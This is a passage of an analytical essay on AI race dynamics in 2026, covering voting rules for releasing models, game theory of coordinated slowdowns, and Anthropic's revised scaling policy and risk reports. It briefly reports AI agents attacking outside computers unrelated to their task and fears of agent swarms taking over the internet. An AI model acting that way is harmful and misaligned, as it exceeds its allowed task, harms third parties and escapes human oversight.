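The 41% figure assumes that developers make mistakes independently, but they use similar methods and tests, so their errors are probably correlated. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all five share a false belief that makes the model look safe, and separate errors are just likely enough to keep each developer's total chance of a mistake at 10%.

| How the five developers err | At least one releases a harmful model | A majority approves it |
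|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41% | 0.9% |
| Partly from a shared false belief | 28% | 5.1% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

As developers' errors become more correlated, the unilateralist's curse weakens, but the benefit of voting shrinks faster. A majority vote reduces the risk nearly fiftyfold when errors are independent, but only about fivefold when they are partly shared. Reviewers from outside the industry would help if they make different mistakes from the developers.

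The argument also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. Commey instead describes a company that weighs its profit from a release against only the harm it will bear itself. If the release earns the company 10 units and causes society 100 units of harm, of which the company bears 5%, the company gains 5 units by going ahead. It has made no error, and four competitors with the same incentives would also vote for release. A company that expects a rival to release anyway may also see little point in waiting.

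A company can also profit from withholding a model, since a dramatic warning about it is advertising. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's decision reflects its estimate of the danger, its commercial interests or both. They can't even be sure that Z.ai made a mistake with GLM-5.3. If the model helped small defenders more than it helped attackers, Anthropic's policy was the harmful one, because it was too restrictive.

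### When one party can block a good release

If every developer has to agree, the curse is reversed, and a single developer can wrongly block a useful release. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a release would be useful and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, requiring unanimity blocks it 41% of the time. The next table shows how the chances of wrongly releasing a model and wrongly blocking one change with the number of votes a release needs, again assuming that errors are independent.

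| Votes needed for release | A harmful model gets out | A useful model stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority rule treats both errors alike, but they may not be equally bad. In the first section's example, a missed warning does 855 units of harm and a false alarm does 45. If half of all models submitted for a vote were dangerous, the expected loss from errors would be 3.9 units per model under majority rule and 2.0 if four votes were needed to release a model. If only 5% were dangerous, majority rule would be better, with a loss of 0.7 units instead of 3.5. The best rule therefore depends partly on the share of submitted models that are dangerous, which nobody can measure.

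A group could reduce this difficulty by requiring more votes for releases that can't be undone. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall published weights, so it would make sense to require three votes to host a model and four to publish its weights. Blocking a release also does less damage if the group can reconsider after a few months.

### What a joint decision would need

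Project Glasswing's members received Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws, not to vote on its release. A real joint decision would need to involve every company that could release a similar model soon, including Chinese ones, but it should also involve others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who judged the project harmful and never developed the ability. Including representatives of the people at risk, and experts who earn nothing from a release, would also make it harder for a shared commercial interest to decide the outcome.

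The members would need evidence from sources besides the applicant. Government institutes already test models from both countries, and they could report privately to the group when publication would help attackers. Each member should record a judgment before hearing the others', or members could end up following whoever spoke first. According to Commey, reviewers would have to estimate how soon each kind of attacker and defender could get a substitute for the model, how many defenders would get a head start, how quickly they could use it, and how much misuse the safeguards would prevent.

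The losing side would also have to obey the result of the vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks, and the pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. This shows that voluntary restraint can work, but AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, and it would probably take a law or treaty to make them obey a vote. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Excluding that country from the vote seems fair but would not stop it from going ahead.

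The group would have to work quickly. If open-weight models remain about six months behind, anyone might be able to download a model with the same abilities by the end of a six-month review. The group could save time by agreeing on its tests and voting rules before a company submits a model, and by giving defenders access during the review.

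## Researchers and companies call for a slowdown while development speeds up

The unilateralist's curse arises because some developers misjudge a danger, but a race can be dangerous even if all of them judge it correctly. In 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies spoke in favor of slowing progress, but AI development sped up. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had decided together.

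### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and that July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI.

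The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. They did not say who would decide whether the conditions had been met, and the leading companies continued development.

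In July 2026, 1,171 employees of those companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Earlier that month, the AI Futures Project had gone further by proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

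In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade above 10%. Klainerman lists higher estimates, including a reported 70% within three years by Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's estimate assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so it was partly an argument for both.

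A few days later, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly building its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

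Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take the time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He hoped to gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of ability.

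He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about research on the models themselves. But the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* complained that the world lacked the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, and governments could have started building them in 2023.

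According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favorably. President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). But the White House later recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, and it arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI had already paused parts of its development after its agents' attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

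On November 5 METR reported that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). That month Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". On November 18 the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthropic was asking for slower progress while speeding up, and had also withdrawn an earlier promise to pause. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, so this behavior isn't necessarily hypocritical, though it looks that way.

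### How many people want a slowdown

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of surveyed AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That majority includes both people who want a modest delay and people who want a complete halt. They also might not want their own laboratory or country to slow down alone.

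A University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers in summer 2024 found less concern. About four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew (2025). More than half (54%) saw more benefits than risks, and only 9% saw more risks. More than half of researchers in the later survey favored a slowdown, which is a stronger position than opposing the fastest possible development, and this suggests that opinion has shifted. But the surveys used different questions, and researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its dangers.

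Most Americans also want slower progress. Hendrix found five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% considered the pace too fast and 8% too slow. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, while a little under half said the same about competing with China.

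### Why wide support may change nothing

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each outcome to one developer. It lists two possible values for racing alone because the argument depends on that value.

| The developer's choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone is worth 5 | 5 | 2 |
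| Race, if racing alone is worth 3 | 3 | 2 |

If racing alone is worth 5, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 5 rather than 4 if the other slows down and 2 rather than 1 if the other races. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the winner would probably lose control of what it built, a developer's best choice depends on its rival. It should slow down if its rival does, since slowing down together is worth 4, and race if its rival races. In this situation, called an assurance game, both developers could slow down and have no reason to regret it, but they could also both race because they don't trust each other.

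In either game, both developers would gladly sign a statement calling for a joint slowdown, because it would give each of them 4 instead of 2. Thousands of people can therefore sign such a statement sincerely without anyone changing what they do.

The remedies differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to slow down, so somebody has to enforce the promise. A penalty deters racing if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught is more than 1 unit. If inspectors would catch only a quarter of violations, the penalty would have to be more than 4 units. Developers who expect to face the same choice repeatedly could also punish a racer by racing in every later round. The racer would gain 1 unit once and then lose 2 units in each later round, so slowing down is worthwhile if the chance of each further round is at least one in three. But a developer that reached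 self-improving AI first might gain a permanent lead, leaving no later round in which to punish it.

In the assurance game, developers will slow down without a penalty for racing if they are confident enough that the others will too. Let q be the chance that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4q + (1 − q) on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so slowing down is better if q is above one half. That threshold is harder to reach with more developers. Suppose there are five, and a single racer would spoil the slowdown. If each developer thinks the other four are each 80% likely to slow down, independently, the chance that all four will is 41%. That is below one half, so everyone races.

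Several proposals try to provide this confidence. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers promise to stop work only if enough others do the same, so nobody risks stopping alone. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause and other developers should pause related work. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) suggests that companies and governments file plans with a public authority, stating what they would do in a given emergency and what would trigger that response. They might also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act, which would help in a prisoner's dilemma too. Companies can't arrange all of this among themselves because, as Amodei acknowledges, some kinds of coordination raise legal problems.

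The parties may have different payoffs. Trump's remark implies that he values winning alone very highly. If one side values racing alone at 5 and the other at 3, the first will race whatever the other does, and the second will race because it knows this. Better verification would not help, but convincing evidence that even the winner would lose control of its AI might, because it would lower the value the first side puts on racing alone.

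Uncertainty about the danger makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players share the cost of keeping their group from crossing a catastrophic climate threshold. When players don't know where the threshold is, their joint investment collapses, even if they want to cooperate and understand the stakes. AI developers are in much the same position, because they don't know what level of AI ability would be catastrophic.

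### A model of the race

The choice between racing and slowing down is a matter of degree. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the probability of avoiding disaster is that team's s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

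Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same s. A team that raises its safety by a tiny amount x gains x whenever it wins, which happens one time in n. But its chance of winning falls by x/μ, and each victory it loses to a rival costs it es. The gain and the loss balance when 1/n = es/μ, which gives:

s = μ/(ne)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. Adding teams lowers s because each team is less likely to win and so gains less from its own caution. More enmity also lowers s because each team has more to lose when a rival wins.

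If everyone knows every team's capability, the runner-up can beat a leader with advantage Δ and safety level s by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. It will do so if winning this way is worth more than the (1 − e)s it would get from losing, so the leader must keep its own safety level at or below Δ/e to stay ahead. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), so the leader often has little room for caution.

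| Teams | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster if no capabilities are known | Chance of disaster if all are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

These figures are for μ = 1 and are averaged over all possible gaps between the teams. Information is most harmful when there are two teams with moderate enmity. Both would be completely safe without information, but a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how little safety it must give up to win.

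The model exaggerates by assuming that there is a single winner and that safety work always slows a team down, but customers may prefer a safer product. The model's result about information applies to what rivals can do, not to whether they are keeping their promises. An inspector inside a company would learn both. In its November assessment, METR noted that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might speed up other developers. The model supports some secrecy of this kind, as long as the evaluators can still tell outsiders whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

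The number of teams may also grow. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, 54% expected the ability to develop frontier AI to spread to dozens of states and other groups by 2035, while 46% expected it to remain with a few. If the majority is right, any agreement will eventually need many more members.

### Three international attempts in November 2026

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could build some of the confidence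 in one another that an assurance game requires. But without common limits there is no breach to detect, and the declaration lacks the two countries whose rivalry is the usual reason given for not slowing down.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked the world's governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). No country has signed anything, and Guterres has no power to compel them. A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty, but AI can advance a lot in that time.

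The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a third attempt on November 30. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. The compact is still a proposal, with no signatories or obligations. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. That may be the wrong order, because Google DeepMind is based in London and a British law would show other governments that Britain was ready to restrain a leading developer.

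The hotline between the United States and China may be more useful than any of these, since it connects the two main rivals. Either government can use it to tell the other about an accident, but not to check how fast the other is developing AI. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said an agreement to slow AI could be even harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

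### The case against slowing down

A careful developer that slows down alone may let a careless one take the lead. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of building the first powerful AI, and the risk of disaster is 5% if it does and 20% if a rival does. The total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%. If slowing down cut the company's own risk to 2% but its chance of being first to 20%, the total risk would rise to 16.4%. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, as long as the company really is much more careful than its rivals. If their risk were also 5%, the same slowdown would reduce the total from 5% to 4.4%. Every company has an interest in believing that it is the careful one, and Amodei concedes that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic.

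Delay also postpones the benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. That is a tiny reduction for the concerned group in the 2023 project, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%, but well over half of the danger for the sceptics, who put it at 0.12%. This comparison leaves out future generations and disasters short of extinction.

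Some opponents think the danger is smaller than either group supposed. Franzen argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people could use other AIs to fight back. The first claim is weak, since great intelligence does not guarantee concern for others. The second might hold, but only if people could control the defending AIs. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

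A slowdown could also concentrate power, because somebody has to decide who may train a model and how fast. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed his plan. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's advantage. That is a good reason for governments to write the rules and for people outside the industry to check them, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

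China has a similar reason for suspicion. Amodei wrote that pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead, and his plan includes both talks with China and continued limits on its access to advanced chips. Chinese critics called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. China's government may value a slowdown that keeps the country permanently in second place at much less than 4, and it might then prefer to race even if it trusted the Americans completely.

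The claim that others will not stop can therefore be a correct prediction or a convenient excuse. A Treasury official told Axios, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If that is the real obstacle, the United States should be willing to offer China a joint slowdown and to pay for ways of checking that both countries comply. Trump's wish to keep the lead suggests that he might refuse even if China agreed. Amodei earlier argued that a substantial slowdown was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he still doubted how far they would cooperate, but he had become more worried about what would happen if nobody slowed down.

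## A company promises to pause, then withdraws the promise

In September 2023, three years before its chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down, Anthropic promised to stop on its own if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced most of that promise with recommendations for all leading AI companies. That November it announced it had reached one of the thresholds it had worried about most, the point at which AI doubles the speed of AI progress. It did not stop, and its February policy did not require it to.

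### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of if-then commitments, which are promises made in advance to apply certain safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a capability threshold. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it against theft and misuse before releasing it. People can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about how likely AI is to reach the threshold. Someone who expects that to happen next year can accept the rule because it will soon apply, and someone who thinks it will never happen can accept it because the rule would never restrict anyone.

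Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was a basic set, and ASL-3 was a stricter set meant mainly to keep people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels mostly undefined because it could not yet tell what such capable models would need. It had expected some of those safeguards to be too hard for one company and had hoped governments would help by the time the safeguards were needed.

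A company that won't train or release a model without adequate safeguards has to pause whenever its models improve faster than its safeguards. Anthropic accepted this consequence in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The change log in the 2026 version describes the 2024 revision as maintaining Anthropic's "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

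The promise had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer put the world at serious risk because it had passed a threshold, or was about to pass one, without equivalent protection. If it did, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The company now describes the old policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which omits this exception.

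The policy did change how companies behaved. Anthropic built filters to block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, and in May 2025 it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such frameworks.

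### What stayed binding in version 3.0

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It lists the measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and separately lists measures that Anthropic recommends to every leading developer but "cannot commit to following" alone.

The lists differ most for AI that could dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that not even a hostile state could steal such a model and cause a catastrophe with it, that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Its own plan consists mostly of activities that a company could carry out and still find its model unsafe. Anthropic will pursue ambitious security research, keep complete logs of its AI development, examine its models' behavior systematically and publish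 the results.

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. The last row of the table follows from the others.

| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong argument for safety | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
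| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Try to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Several competitors are close, and at least one is poorly protected | No promise to delay |

The last situation is the most dangerous and the most likely. The promise to match well-protected competitors could still help in an assurance game, where each company would slow down if it were sure that the others would. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" about all its competitors, and Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough.

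The new version also added duties to inform the public. Anthropic must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that it calls "not hard commitments" but on which it promises to grade itself publicly. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must get an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions.

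Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether a risk report is adequate. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, have to approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other companies already create.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic had found its test results ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but it could hardly persuade competitors and governments to act on evidence that left its own staff unsure. This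 difficulty is a good reason to stop expecting thresholds to create agreement, but a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because the company had already shown that it could act without being certain.

Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, particularly in Washington, where politicians had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. Anthropic counts state and European laws among the scaling policy's successes, but those laws mostly require companies to publish their plans. California's SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its published framework, but Anthropic addresses that law in a separate document, so the law probably doesn't make the scaling policy's promises legally binding.

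The most important reason was that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards it would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND on protecting AI models from theft, which described security that would stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Under the old policy, Anthropic would not train a model that needed protection nobody could provide. It changed the policy shortly before it might have had to hold back a model for that reason.

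Anthropic defends this as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. As in the previous section's example of the careful company, this argument holds only if Anthropic is much more careful than its competitors. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of a prediction about its competitors.

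Supporters of the change can add that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold. Its own employees made that judgment, and the company would have to stop if they said yes. On February 10, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Employees making a subjective judgment will be tempted to say no if a yes would force their company to take expensive precautions. They can be honest more easily if a declaration has few consequences for the company, but such a declaration protects nobody unless someone else acts on it.

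### Whether a company can bind itself

The main criticism of the policy is that Anthropic can rewrite it, so it is not a commitment. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised it at least eight times. In 2024 the company decided that a certain level of autonomous ability, which had required stricter safeguards, would require only more tests. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one set three days late. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it exempted itself from protecting models against sophisticated insiders.

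Some revisions tightened the rules. Anthropic added thresholds in 2025, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But only people within the company's own governance can change the policy. The chief executive and the safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's share prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

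A company might keep a promise like this at first and break it later because keeping it becomes more expensive. Suppose breaking a public promise would do a company 10 units of harm through lost trust among its customers, staff and regulators. If the promised safeguards cost 3 units, the company will keep its promise. If a long pause would cost 50 units, it will break or rewrite the promise, unless its leaders care about safety enough to bear the other 40. Anthropic says it could implement ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but that the higher levels might prove impossible without collective action. For a promise to survive a cost of 50 units, somebody outside the company has to be able to impose a larger penalty. The penalty could be set by law, or it could be a large bond that the company would forfeit.

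Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company made its original promise when language models did little more than chat, and that it could not have known which safeguards would make sense for later models. If companies could never revise a voluntary policy, they would promise less or nothing. Anthropic also publicly announced and explained the change before any model had reached the higher levels.

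The company had three main options: keep the promise and prepare to pause alone, define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could always comply, or rewrite the promise. It rejected the loose definitions because they would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy, and rewrote the promise.

Openly rewriting the promise was better than quietly weakening it, because outsiders could see that the protection had gone. No leading company has tried pausing alone, so nobody knows whether rewriting the promise was better than keeping it. A lone pause might have let less careful companies take the lead, or it might have shown governments that the danger was serious enough for a company to give up revenue.

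The defenders' arguments justify changing the terms of the promise, but they don't justify letting Anthropic alone decide when to change them. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to loosen a safeguard only if an outside body agreed that the evidence had changed. Even a sincere company will find good reasons to change a promise that has become hard to keep, and outsiders can't easily tell those reasons from excuses.

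### A threshold that is hard to measure

An if-then commitment also needs a condition that people can check. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic set the threshold for automated research at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean AI that doubled researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant AI that doubled the pace of progress in AI's overall abilities, and said that the clarification did not significantly change the policy.

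*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why overall progress speeds up much less than researchers do. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power, and AI researchers mainly improve the algorithms. If each normally accounts for half of progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If algorithms account for two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

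Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the rate of improvement in algorithms is proportional to the square root of labor. Tripling that rate would therefore take nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times the labor. She raises this to about ten times for today's Anthropic because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

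On the other reading, AI would have to double only researchers' effective labor. By the same reasoning, algorithms would then improve √2, or 1.41, times as fast, and with the half-and-half split, overall progress would be 21% faster. A company could therefore pass this productivity threshold long before the one Anthropic chose. Anthropic may always have meant the later threshold, but readers of version 3.0 could not be sure, and Anthropic was free to settle the question itself.

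Anthropic changed the definition again in July. According to Cotra, the company now meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power. The new wording is better because a company that expects to pass a danger point shouldn't have to pass it before the threshold applies. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement.

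The standard of proof matters as much as the definition. In 2024 Anthropic required itself to show that its models were far enough from a threshold, so doubt favored stricter safeguards. In version 3.0 the threshold applies when the company determines that a model could double the pace of progress, so doubt is a reason not to apply it. Suppose AI multiplies the pace of progress by a factor that rises by 0.1 a month, and measurements of that factor have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.3. A company that has to be 90% sure the factor is below 2 must act when its estimate reaches 1.62. A company that waits until it is 90% sure the factor is above 2 acts at 2.38, nearly eight months later, when models could have improved a great deal.

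AI companies are now looking for a better measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would promise not to cross each limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much better at AI research. Pachocki's proposal is another if-then commitment,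 and it would need a good measure and someone to enforce it.

### Two versions of the August risk report

Self-assessment would be a problem even with a perfect measure. Version 3.0 required Anthropic to judge its own risks in public. In May, an outside review by METR (2026) found that the evidence in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. The report also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it completely.

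Anthropic published its next report on August 14, covering the period to July 15. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it as less confident in that rating because its models had reached the top of the best tests. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

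According to Anthropic's public report, AI had sped up the company's work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic gave METR a less definite private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

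The public statement accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, which the company had reason to think was too high, but it was misleading about the threshold. With the typical error of 0.3 from the earlier example, an estimate of 1.97 leaves a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. If Anthropic's estimate was probably too high, the chance would be lower, but still far from negligible. Readers of the public version would have concluded that the company had not reached the threshold, although the private version made clear that it might have.

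The August report also disclosed a failure in safeguards that Anthropic had counted as a success. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. When Anthropic wrote in February that ASL-3 had proved feasible, it had not yet noticed the gap, so even an honest self-assessment could miss the failure.

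Still, the public knows about the gap because Anthropic published it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he first doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. Such disclosure is the best argument for version 3.0, since it gives critics specific statements to check. Outsiders learned little from a promise to pause that Anthropic never had to keep.

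### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

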